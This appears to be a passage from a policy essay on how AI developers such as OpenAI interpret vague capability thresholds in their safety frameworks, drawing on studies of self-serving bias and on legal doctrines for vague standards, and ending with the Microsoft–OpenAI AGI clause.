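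An alert threshold doesn't have to match the words exactly. Nobody can say which test score corresponds to a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, but it is easier to choose a score that a model would probably reach before the cost falls that far. If the alert comes too early, the developer loses some time on extra testing and preparation.

The drawback is that someone still has to decide how to treat a model that has set off the alarm but hasn't been shown to reach the level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed the canary tests, whereas Google DeepMind treated its warning as a reason to prepare and left Gemini 2.5 Pro below the level. The two companies used different tests and thresholds, so the difference doesn't show that either was wrong. But the same kind of evidence can create an immediate duty at one company and lead to preparation at another.

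### Who can check a score, and who can change it?

An expert survey is more independent than a staff survey because the experts don't work for the developer, but the developer still chooses them, writes the questions and decides how to use the answers. OpenAI wrote that the survey of 14 experts "informed" its thresholds alongside internal discussion, so the experts didn't set the numbers themselves. If OpenAI published the questions and anonymous answers without the technical details, outsiders could see how far it had departed from the experts' advice, with little risk of helping anyone build a weapon.

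A benchmark is the easiest of these methods to repeat. OpenAI can give the same 41 bugs to every new model, and anyone who knew the threshold would reach the same verdict from the same score. Outsiders can't run the test or check the verdict, because the bugs come from OpenAI's private research and the threshold is unpublished. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the bugs secret, because a model trained on them could score well without being any better at debugging. That reason doesn't apply to the threshold, since knowing the passing score wouldn't help a model find bugs.

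Staff surveys are harder to repeat, even inside the company. Employees may come to expect more of a model after using it for a few months, and a survey for the next model may reach different people. Asking the same people about both an old and a new model would show how much of the change in answers came from the models.

Developers need to be able to revise all of these numbers. OpenAI expects to change its methods and thresholds in biology as it learns more, and the leaked variable name shows why a developer shouldn't have to keep a faulty test. But a developer could also change a threshold because it dislikes a result. OpenAI reported that it had started work on replacements for its two faulty tests before it began testing Astra, and it published Astra's scores on both the old and new tests. Astra scored below every threshold in both sets, so changing the tests did not affect its rating.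 Nobody outside the company could make the same check on the debugging benchmark, because its threshold is unpublished and they wouldn't see a change.

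## Do people read a vague standard differently when they have something at stake?

A developer that interprets its own capability threshold has a stake in the answer, because finding that a model has crossed the threshold delays a release. Experiments with auditors, tax advisers, lawyers and students suggest that people with a stake often favor the reading that suits them, even when told to be neutral. But the bias can also be toward caution, and in some experiments it was small or absent.

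### Auditors and tax advisers

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and may want them to accept flattering figures. In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, one that makes its finances look better. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated", a phrase about as vague as OpenAI's "reasonably hardened".

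The researchers varied engagement risk, which is the risk that working for this client would harm the auditor, for example through a lawsuit. They also varied the accounting standard, so that deciding the amount could be reasonably estimated justified the aggressive method for some auditors and the conservative one for others. Real standards can differ in this way. A rule on losses might make a company record a loss now if it can reasonably estimate it, which makes its results look worse, while a rule on sales might let it record revenue now if it can reasonably estimate how many customers will return their purchases, which makes its results look better.

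Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors interpreted "reasonably estimated" to support the result they wanted. At moderate risk, they interpreted whichever standard they had been given as allowing the aggressive method, and at high risk, they interpreted it as requiring the conservative method. If they had simply had a loose idea of the phrase, they would have applied it loosely under both standards, allowing the aggressive method under one and requiring the conservative method under the other.

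An auditor may have good reason to be more careful with a risky client, but the likelihood of being sued doesn't change whether someone can reasonably estimate an amount.

Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) found that a stricter standard did not make tax practitioners report less aggressively. Their two experiments compared a vague verbal threshold for disclosure with a more stringent numerical one. Under the verbal threshold, practitioners used the vagueness of the wording to justify aggressive reporting. Under the numerical threshold, they used their leeway in judging the evidence instead, enough to make their decisions just as aggressive.

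Suppose a rule lets an adviser claim a doubtful deduction without disclosing the doubt if there is "reasonable" support for it. An adviser who thinks the deduction has a 25% chance of surviving a challenge can call the support reasonable. If the rule requires at least a one-in-three chance, 25% is too low. But the adviser can still reread the same court decisions, give more weight to the favorable ones, and raise the estimate to 35%.

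A developer could do much the same if its threshold required exploits against ten systems instead of "many", because it would still have to decide whether to count an exploit that works only half the time, or one that the model finished after a second prompt. An outsider who checked only the count would miss the bias in those decisions.

Tax practitioners may be an extreme case, though, because clients pay them to argue for a low tax bill. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to assess risk, so its members have less reason to look for the most favorable reading.

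### People who are given a side

Auditors and tax advisers chose their professions, and people who choose different jobs may already think differently. Other researchers avoided this problem by assigning roles at random.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, divided 98 business students into pairs. In each pair, one student played a motorcyclist who was suing for $100,000 after an accident and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for a close guess. The award was $30,560. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each student paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without one.

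The motorcyclists' guesses were, on average, about $21,800 higher than the drivers', and nine of the 26 pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked students in a separate group of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. In that group, the average gap was about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle.

In the researchers' earlier work, just knowing about the bias had not helped. Students who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

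The bias seems to arise while people read. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the accident experiment in which some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and recording their guesses. The experimenters reasoned that people can take in information selectively more easily than they can change an unbiased estimate later. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this and related studies and concludes that the bias comes from "selective evaluation of information".

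Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, later tried to replicate that earlier version. They also found fewer settlements when participants knew their role before reading, but the effect was much smaller, and their statistical analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole fall in settlements. That seems generous, since the replication gives some support to the idea that people weigh arguments in their own favor but weakens the claim that this often makes negotiations fail.

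*Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) reports a close variant of a 2015 study of self-serving beliefs. It used a larger sample and did not reproduce the earlier study's main results. If anything, participants' beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. The experiment wasn't about interpreting a text, but its result is a reason not to assume that people always believe what suits them.

The evidence is stronger for legal questions. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three as a classroom exercise. One student represented the government, one represented the defendant, and one played the judge. Most learned their role 40 minutes or less before predicting who would win in the Supreme Court. More than half of those who had represented the government predicted that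 it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had represented the defendant. The share among the judges was in between.

In two semesters, Spamann reminded half the students that they were no longer advocates and asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. Longer work on a case doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Spamann cites a study by Eigen and Listokin that found it in law students who had typically spent over 30 hours preparing for a mock trial.

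These students gained nothing by predicting a win for their own side. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) had participants act as prosecutor or defense counsel, then offered them a substantial reward for accuracy after they had left those roles. The bias persisted, so the participants were probably not just pretending to believe in their side. Even employees of an AI company who don't stand to gain financially might therefore disagree about a threshold because some have spent months preparing a launch and others have spent months looking for dangers.

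### Asking a different question

The wording of the question can reduce the influence of a reader's preferences. The legal scholars Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani first showed this in 2010, when they asked nearly 1,000 law students whether various statutes were ambiguous. In their abstract, quoted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), they note that calling a statute ambiguous could mean either that the reader is unsure what it means or that readers as a group would disagree about it, however sure each of them is.

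When researchers asked students whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, those with strong views about who should win were much less likely to say yes. The answers depended much less on those views when the question was whether an ordinary reader would find it ambiguous.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits this result only in part. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI who had a strong view, saw no ambiguity in the company's wording. OpenAI also had a stake but did see ambiguity, which was useful to it because it made the company's reading look like a reasonable choice instead of a broken promise.

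In a second study, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, asked more than 1,500 law students what statutes meant. One case concerned a law against "knowingly" transporting child pornography. The defendant had sold such a video but claimed not to know the performer was a minor, and the students had to decide whether "knowingly" applied to the performer's age. The dispute over long-range autonomy in OpenAI's framework involves the same kind of ambiguity.

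The students said who they wanted to win, and the researchers told them to set that preference aside when interpreting the text. The table gives the percentage who chose the government's reading.

| Question | Strongly wanted the government to win | Strongly wanted the defendant to win |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading better fits the ordinary meaning? | 85% | 11% |
| Which reading would ordinary readers think fits better? | 37% | 40% |

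Students' preferences made a difference of 74 percentage points when they gave their own view, but almost no difference when they predicted the view of ordinary readers.

The child pornography case showed the strongest effect of the four that Farnsworth and colleagues describe in detail. They also combined all four in a regression, with preferences and readings both on a scale from 1 (for the defendant) to 4 (for the government). Each one-point change in preference went with a change in the student's reading of:

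- 0.53 points when the question was about ordinary meaning
- 0.48 points when it was about what the drafters intended
- 0.21 points when it was about ordinary readers

The strongest supporters of each side differ by three points in preference. The regression therefore predicts that their readings differ by 1.6 points on ordinary meaning (3 × 0.53) but only 0.6 points on ordinary readers (3 × 0.21).

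Asking students about the drafters hardly helped, and their predictions of what a court would decide also matched their preferences. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people imagine legislators and judges as sensible and so assume that those officials agree with them. People may find it easier to imagine ordinary readers disagreeing because they think of those readers as a little less sharp than themselves.

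The study has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't assign the preferences at random, so some students may have preferred a side because the statute seemed to favor it. The students could also agree about what ordinary readers think and still be wrong.

The ordinary-reader question would also need to change for a technical word such as "hardened", because most people have no opinion on what it means. OpenAI could ask its staff how security engineers at other companies would interpret the word. But staff might imagine those engineers as sensible people who agree with them, as the students apparently did with judges, so it would be better to ask the engineers directly.

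### Text or purpose?

In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz tested whether the method of interpretation matters. In one story, passengers could claim $400 if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Some participants read that the crew's negligence had seriously inconvenienced a sympathetic passenger. Others read that bad weather had barely affected a habitual complainer. The law in the story made fault and inconvenience irrelevant.

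Katz told participants to focus on the plain meaning of the text, on what the legislature would have intended, or on the most reasonable policy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often participants sided with sympathetic people than with unsympathetic ones.

| Instruction | Laypeople, four stories | Legal practitioners, two stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | −1.5 | 8.6 |
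| Legislature's intention | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Policy | 26.4 | 27.9 |

The practitioners' results leave out two other stories, in which Katz found no significant sympathy bias among them.

This seems to conflict with the law students' results, where preferences affected their reading of the ordinary meaning at least as much as their reading of the drafters' intentions. The source of the bias may explain the difference. Katz's participants could avoid bias by ignoring details about the passenger, which an instruction to concentrate on the text helps them do. The law students had opinions about the outcome itself, which they couldn't put aside by ignoring a few facts.

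A developer's interest in a release is more like the students' opinions, so an instruction to stick to the text might not remove much bias. But Katz's results raise a concern about readings based on a threshold's purpose, such as the one that best supports OpenAI's finding on Astra. Someone with the opposite stake could also appeal to purpose, for example by arguing that OpenAI never meant to delay useful tools over a couple of exploits. This risk is smaller with OpenAI's framework than in Katz's study, where participants had no information about what the legislature wanted. The framework describes the catastrophes it is meant to prevent, which limits what a reader can plausibly claim about its purpose.

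Published reasons may not reveal the bias. Katz asked the legal practitioners to explain their decisions, and in the flight story only 14 of 329 cited the irrelevant details. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn that Katz describes, a defendant's irrelevant characteristics influenced judges, but the judges gave only legal and policy reasons. A developer could likewise give respectable reasons in a system card for a decision that depended on something else.

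Professionals aren't always biased. Katz also cites a study in which sympathy made no difference to 61 federal judges deciding an ordinary car-accident case, and another in which judges and lawyers avoided a political bias that affected laypeople and law students. Experience with a kind of decision may help people avoid bias. If so, developers are at a disadvantage, because few people have had to decide whether a model can exploit "many" hardened systems.

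### When stakes should affect the meaning

Stakes can affect how people read a vague standard without biasing them. A hiker planning an afternoon walk and one crossing a desert can reasonably disagree about whether two liters is "a lot of water."

In *Shifting Sands*, the philosopher Delia Graff Fara (2000) builds a theory of vagueness around our interests. She analyzes "expensive" as "costs a lot", and "costs a lot" as costing significantly more than the norm. Whether a difference is significant depends on our interests. One of her examples is the phrase "enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes". Whether it is vague depends partly on what Smith wants to do with the coffee. It has a sharp cutoff if Smith needs exactly 200 grains for an experiment, but not if Smith wants a decent cup.

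The same analysis could apply to "many". If we are trying to prevent a catastrophe that one exploit could cause, a model that can exploit five hardened systems can exploit significantly more than the norm. Five may be insignificant if we only want to estimate the average quality of the world's software.

It is harder to decide whose interests count when interpreting a capability threshold. OpenAI adopted the threshold to prevent severe harm, so the relevant interests are those of people who could suffer that harm, and perhaps those of defenders who would lose access to a useful model. OpenAI's revenue isn't among them. If a developer's interest in releasing a model counted, a launch date could change what "many" means, and a self-serving reading would be correct by definition. One way to separate the relevant interests from the commercial one is to ask whether OpenAI would read the threshold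 the same way if a rival's model had produced the same results, since the danger to the public would be the same but OpenAI's commercial interest would be reversed.

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticizes Graff Fara's theory. On Stanley's reading of the theory, the content of a vague word stays the same, but a sentence containing it can be true or false depending on when it is evaluated. That would be awkward for a promise, because the same five exploits could be "many" in August but not in October if people's interests changed, even if the model and the wording did not. A developer could reduce the problem by recording which interests the threshold protects when it writes the threshold.

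Even if the theory is wrong about what vague words mean, it may describe how people use them. Égré and Cova's participants, for instance, had a lower threshold for saying that "many" had died than for saying that "many" had survived.

The psychologists Weber and Hilton, and later Harris and Corner, found that people also take words for probability to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe. A patient might take a doctor's "likely" to mean 60% for a mild rash but 75% for permanent blindness.

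This could make a developer either more or less cautious, depending on where the word appears. Suppose testers report that a model is "likely" to be able to shut down a power grid. Executives who read this as 75% instead of 60% will be more worried. But the word also appears in a rule. Under OpenAI's framework, the company starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. If the executives read "likely" as 75% here too, they will wait for stronger evidence before they start.

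People may not carry the higher number over from a report to a rule. They might choose 75% for blindness because they suspect doctors of softening bad news, a suspicion that doesn't apply to a rule. It would also make little sense to demand more certainty before guarding against a worse harm. Severity is a good reason to act on a lower probability, but that is a decision about how much risk to accept and doesn't require changing what "likely" means.

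### Which way would a developer lean?

A developer with a finished model and strong competitors resembles the auditors at moderate risk. It gains from a lenient reading and may not expect to suffer for it, so it would tend to find that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. After a public accident, the developer is more like the auditors at high risk. Missing a crossed threshold could now lead to lawsuits and new regulation, which makes the cautious reading more attractive.

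OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are consistent with this pattern. In February it narrowly interpreted its duty to have safeguards, and in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, it generously interpreted the Critical threshold. But two decisions are too few to identify a company's motives, and these are also consistent with honest judgment, since they concerned different parts of the framework and Astra was far more capable at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex. A Critical rating may also have commercial value, because it advertises how powerful a model is.

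Critics' roles may also bias how they read a standard. The Midas Project's staff could be as quick to see a broken promise as Spamann's students were to see a win for their side. Spamann notes that when two groups make systematically different predictions, at least one must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

The experiments involved accountants, students, lawyers and members of the public, so applying their results to AI developers is an inference. Some differences suggest that developers would be less biased. A committee can argue about a reading for weeks, and it has to defend its decision in writing, which Katz notes can reduce sympathy bias. Other differences suggest that developers would be more biased. Most participants had little to gain, whereas a delayed release can cost a developer a lot of money, and the members of an internal committee all work for the same company.

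A developer could measure this effect by giving employees and outside security engineers an old set of test results with the names removed. It would tell half of each group that the results came from its own next release, and the other half that they came from a competitor's. If employees were less likely to say "many" when they thought the model was their company's, but outsiders were not, the developer would know that the employees' stake was affecting how they read the threshold.

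## How do courts and regulators give vague standards a meaning?

Judges and regulators often have to apply vague words while people with a lot at stake argue for the meaning that suits them. They have developed ways to decide when a vague word is made precise and who defines it.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives. If the law instead requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed, that requirement is a standard, because a court decides afterward whether a driver's speed was reasonable. OpenAI's Critical threshold is mostly a standard, since OpenAI decides what "many" and "hardened" cover when it has a model to classify.

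*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that legal rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards.

A rule is therefore a better investment if many cases will arise under it. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r to apply each time, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper if

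R + nr < S + ns, which means n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a rule takes experts 100 days to write and 2 days to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 20 to apply. The rule takes less time overall if there are six or more cases. Millions of people drive every day, so it is worth fixing a speed limit in advance, but OpenAI applies its Critical cybersecurity threshold to only a handful of new models a year.

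Another reason to use a standard is that the cases are novel. A rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, and these errors grow when cases differ from those its drafters had in mind. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a passing score on VulnLMP, its main test in July 2026, it would have had to rewrite the threshold by September, when it retired the test.

Standards make planning harder, though. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out what it requires with little effort. An OpenAI manager scheduling a large training run can't easily prepare for a halt without knowing what would trigger one.

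Kaplow's comparison also involves an adjudicator who judges other people's conduct, whereas OpenAI judges models it built itself. If it leaves the meaning of "hardened" open until a model is ready, it can choose the meaning when it already knows the consequences of each choice. That is a reason to prefer a rule even when a standard would be cheaper.

Standards can become more like rules as people apply them. Once a court has explained why 70 miles per hour was unreasonable on a wet road, the next driver knows more about what "reasonable" means. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical could have clarified "hardened" and "many" in the same way, but OpenAI didn't say which condition Astra had met, so the finding gives little guidance for judging the next model.

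Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Adding detail to a threshold therefore doesn't necessarily turn it into a rule. "Many hardened systems, taking account of their importance and the quality of their defenses" adds detail to "many hardened systems", but someone still has to settle later what it means.

### A vague clause in a $4.3 billion merger

Companies that could afford to negotiate precise wording sometimes choose a vague standard instead. In April 2017, the German healthcare company Fresenius Kabi agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, in a deal that valued Akorn at about $4.3 billion. Fresenius could refuse to complete the purchase if Akorn suffered a "material adverse effect" before the deal closed.

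The companies' definition of a material adverse effect was circular, because it included anything that had a material adverse effect on Akorn's business, results or financial condition. The definition was much more precise about what didn't count. For example, Fresenius accepted the risk of a recession, a war or a decline in the whole industry, unless it hurt Akorn disproportionately.

Akorn's business then collapsed. Its revenue in 2017 was 25% lower than in 2016, and its operating profit turned into a loss. Fresenius also learned of serious problems with the data Akorn had given to the US Food and Drug Administration. It terminated the deal in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make Fresenius complete it.

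Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether these effects were "material". Earlier judges had interpreted the word by asking whether the effect would matter to a reasonable buyer with a long-term perspective, measured in years instead of months.

Courts had not set a cutoff for a material adverse effect. Most of those that had considered a fall in profits of 40% or more had found that it qualified. But one judge had decided that a 64% fall in a meat producer's quarterly earnings did not, because the industry was cyclical and the company was already recovering. Laster compared each of Akorn's quarters with the same quarter a year earlier, to remove seasonal effects. He found that the decline was severe and that its causes would last.

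The problems with Akorn's data were harder to assess. Akorn estimated that fixing them would cost $44 million. Fresenius estimated $254 million, plus a loss of up to $1.9 billion in Akorn's value. Laster considered Akorn's figure not credible and Fresenius's a worst case, and settled on roughly $900 million, or 21% of the value implied by the deal.

Laster then had to decide whether 21% was material, with little help from either company. He admitted relying partly on intuition, which he checked against how investors and companies treat losses of various sizes. Investors commonly call a 20% fall in share prices a bear market. One study found that when a buyer renegotiates after a material adverse effect specific to the company being bought, the price falls by 15% on average. Laster concluded that 21% was material for Akorn but warned against treating any percentage as a general cutoff.

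The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2018. Micheletti and Atkins (2018), in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn*, explain that Delaware's courts had never before allowed a buyer to terminate a merger after finding at trial that a material adverse effect had occurred. In a three-page order, the Supreme Court held that the record "adequately supports" Laster's findings that such an effect had occurred, and it declined to comment on most of his reasoning. The decision therefore gave later courts a clear example of a material adverse effect but no new definition.

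OpenAI could use Laster's method to interpret "many". It would first choose a point of view, such as that of a reasonable person responsible for protecting hospitals and power stations. It would then choose a baseline, such as what skilled human attackers could do in 2025, and ask whether the model's exploits would make a lasting difference to the danger. The word would still be vague, so OpenAI would publish the comparisons behind its answer to let critics identify which step they disagreed with.

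OpenAI can't reproduce the conditions under which Laster worked. He had no stake in the merger and could compare testimony from opposing experts, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works for the company whose model it is assessing. Laster observed that a clause about material adverse effects replaces a dollar figure and leaves the amount to a judge. Two companies can reasonably agree to this when neither of them is the judge.

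Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Akorn's case moved quickly, but the final ruling still came more than seven months after the termination. OpenAI took much less time than that to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

### When can drafters interpret their own words?

US government agencies interpret regulations they wrote themselves, so their position is closer to OpenAI's than Laster's was. The leading case on when judges should accept these interpretations is the Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

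James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982 because of post-traumatic stress disorder. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused after a psychiatrist found that he did not have the disorder. In 2006 he asked the department to reopen his claim, and it agreed to pay him, but only from the date of that request. He could get earlier payments if the department had overlooked "relevant" service records.

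Kisor had found two new records confirming that he had taken part in a battle. The department argued that the records weren't relevant, because it had never doubted that he had been in combat. Kisor argued that a record could be relevant if it related to any other requirement for benefits. A lower court thought both readings of "relevant" were reasonable, so it accepted the department's.

The Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider, because it had decided too quickly that the word was ambiguous and that the department deserved deference. Judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation only under these conditions:

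- **Genuine ambiguity.** The regulation still has more than one reasonable reading after the judge has carefully considered its text, structure, history and purpose.
- **Reasonableness.** The agency's reading is one of those that remain.
- **Official position.** The reading comes from people who have authority to make the agency's policy. A speech by a mid-level official isn't enough.
- **Expertise.** The question draws on what the agency knows better than a judge does.
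- **Considered judgment.** The reading is not a "convenient litigating position" or an excuse for something the agency has already done. It also must not create "unfair surprise" for people who relied on a different understanding.

In a part of the opinion that only four of the nine justices supported, Justice Elena Kagan gave three reasons for judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule. The first is that drafters know what they meant. "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author," she wrote. The second is that agencies understand the technical subject better than judges do, and the third is that a single official reading keeps courts around the country from reaching different answers.

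Kagan accepted that drafters have no special insight into a question they never considered. One of her examples was a regulation that requires mine operators to report a disease within two weeks after it is "diagnosed". The word doesn't settle whether a chest X-ray that scores above a certain level of opacity counts as a diagnosis, or what that level would be. If nobody at the agency thought about X-rays when writing the regulation, the agency has no intended answer to recall. The same may be true of "hardened". If OpenAI's staff did not consider in 2025 whether a browser with default settings should count, any answer they give in 2026 is a new decision.

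In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the similar practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. It did not overrule *Kisor*, which concerns agencies' readings of their own regulations.

### Reading unclear words against the drafter

Contract law, by contrast, has a principle called *contra proferentem* (Latin for "against the one who puts it forward"). When a court finds two reasonable readings of a contract, it chooses the one that is worse for whoever wrote it.

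Suppose a home insurance policy excludes "flood damage" and a pipe bursts in the kitchen. If "flood" could reasonably mean either any large amount of water or only water from outside, the court chooses the narrower meaning and the insurer has to pay. The court favors the customer because the insurer could have written the exclusion more clearly, while the customer could only accept or refuse the policy.

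Judges usually treat this principle as a last resort for deciding who loses when the ordinary methods of interpretation fail. The US Supreme Court took that view in *Lamps Plus v. Varela*, also decided in 2019, and pointed out that the principle doesn't help to discover what the parties intended. The principle has less force when both sides had lawyers and negotiated the wording together, as Akorn and Fresenius did.

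### Applying both to OpenAI

OpenAI's position on GPT-5.3-Codex, that a High model needs safeguards against misalignment only if it also has long-range autonomy, is a good test of both approaches. This is how it compares with the conditions in *Kisor*:

| Condition | Does OpenAI's reading meet it? |
|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | Doubtful, because the framework's appendix treats a lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the duty |
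| Reasonableness | Probably, if the text is ambiguous |
| Official position | Yes, since OpenAI published it in a system card |
| Expertise | Only partly, because the dispute is mostly about how parts of a document fit together |
| Considered judgment | Doubtful, because OpenAI announced it with the first model that would benefit |

A judge who followed *Kisor* would probably not defer to OpenAI. In the company's favor, it published its reading alongside the model, so it wasn't simply inventing a defense in response to critics.

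*Contra proferentem* leads to the same result more directly. If both readings are reasonable, the critics win because OpenAI wrote the text.

The principle is harder to apply to "hardened". A broad meaning that includes default settings burdens OpenAI by making it easier for a model to reach Critical, so reading the word against the company supports the company's own finding on Astra. But a hospital's security team that lost access to Astra's most advanced abilities might prefer the narrow meaning. A judge reading an insurance policy knows which customer the principle is supposed to protect, whereas the public includes both people who need protection from a model and people who need to use it.

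The comparison with an agency fails in a more basic way. Judges defer to agencies because they presume that when Congress gave an agency the power to write regulations, it also wanted the agency to interpret them. No legislature asked OpenAI to write its framework on the public's behalf. OpenAI is also interpreting promises that bind itself, whereas an agency's regulations mainly bind other people. And a judge has the final say on what a regulation means, but no judge can rule on the meaning of a voluntary policy unless some other law allows it.

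This difference also weakens Kagan's answer to the common criticism that deference encourages agencies to write vague regulations and choose the meaning later. Kagan found almost no evidence that they do. She argued that agencies want people to comply, that businesses press them for clear wording, and that a vague regulation lets the next administration change its meaning. OpenAI has weaker reasons to be precise. It does not need clear wording to make someone else comply, and as the business that has to follow the framework, it may prefer some flexibility.

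A voluntary policy isn't a contract with the public either. An insurance customer pays for a policy and can sue if the insurer refuses a claim, but most people who would suffer from a cyberattack have given OpenAI nothing in return for its promises and couldn't sue for breach of contract. Reading every unclear promise against the developer could also discourage developers from making them. An insurer has to offer policies to earn money, but a developer can sell its model without promising anything, except where the law requires it to publish a framework.

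The reasons behind both approaches still apply to a voluntary policy. An interpretation is more credible if a developer publishes it before knowing whom it will help. When a developer has had years to clarify a promise and hasn't, outsiders have good reason to be skeptical of the reading that burdens it least.

### How much human involvement counts?

European regulators have had to interpret "solely" automated, a phrase much like "without human intervention". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical example. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the company must then provide safeguards.

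A literal reading of "solely" would make the right easy to avoid. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal its software recommended, and those decisions would no longer be solely automated.

The EU's national data protection authorities rejected this reading in joint guidelines finalized in 2018. They wrote that a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to be meaningful, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

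The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score for them. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied the score and the lender decided what to do.

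The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which claimed to have made no decision, would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it had not calculated it.

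Both the guidelines and the judgment assess human involvement by a person's real influence on the result. The same test is useful for reading "without human intervention", because a developer might also have a reason to exaggerate human involvement. Suppose a developer required an employee to approve each stage of a model's attack, and the employee always did. The developer could then say that the model had never broken into anything without human intervention and so had not reached the Critical threshold. Under the European approach, the employee's automatic approvals would not count as human intervention.

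The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests looking for the step that determines the outcome. If a model finds a flaw and writes a working exploit, and a person only runs it, the model has taken that step. If an expert finds the flaw and the model only writes the code, the expert may have taken it instead.

This approach doesn't settle whether the experts' second request in OpenAI's browser test counts as intervention. The request influenced the result but not Astra's method, so the answer depends on whether influencing the result is enough.

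The European test also can't be copied word for word, because it has a different purpose. Article 22 protects people from decisions that nobody is in a position to correct, so what matters is whether a person could overrule the software. For a capability threshold, the question is whether the model needed a person's help. The experts who supervised Astra for safety could presumably have stopped it at any time and were competent to judge its work, so they might well count as meaningful human involvement under the guidelines. But they added no skill to the attack, and an attacker could do without them.

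### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that depended on an even vaguer description of an AI capability than the Critical threshold. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

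Almost every part of this definition needs interpreting. "Most" work could mean more than half of all occupations, tasks or wages. Physical work may or may not count. A system could outperform the average worker at a task without outperforming the best one.

The companies changed who could decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and what depended on the answer:

| Version | Who decided | What depended on it |
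|---|---|---|
| Original terms | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology |
| 2023 revision, according to press reports | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval needed for a new financial test | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, some exclusive cloud rights, and access to research methods |
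| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the payments are concerned | The payments no longer depend on AGI |

Under the original terms, OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide the question alone. This was meant to keep a very important technology from coming under purely commercial control. It also let one party to the contract end some of the other's most valuable rights by interpreting a vague definition.

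The 2023 revision reportedly added the idea of "sufficient AGI". The Information reported in December 2024 that the test was whether OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Even with a dollar figure, "capable of generating" requires a prediction, and the two companies could disagree about that as easily as about the word "most". The requirement for Microsoft's approval probably protected Microsoft more than the number did.

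In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They did not name the panel's members, explain how they would be chosen, or publish a more precise definition for them to use. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, regardless of the panel's decision, and included models developed after AGI.

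OpenAI and Microsoft went further in April 2026. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft keeps its license to the models and products, now non-exclusive, through 2032. Declaring AGI would therefore no longer end the payments or the license.

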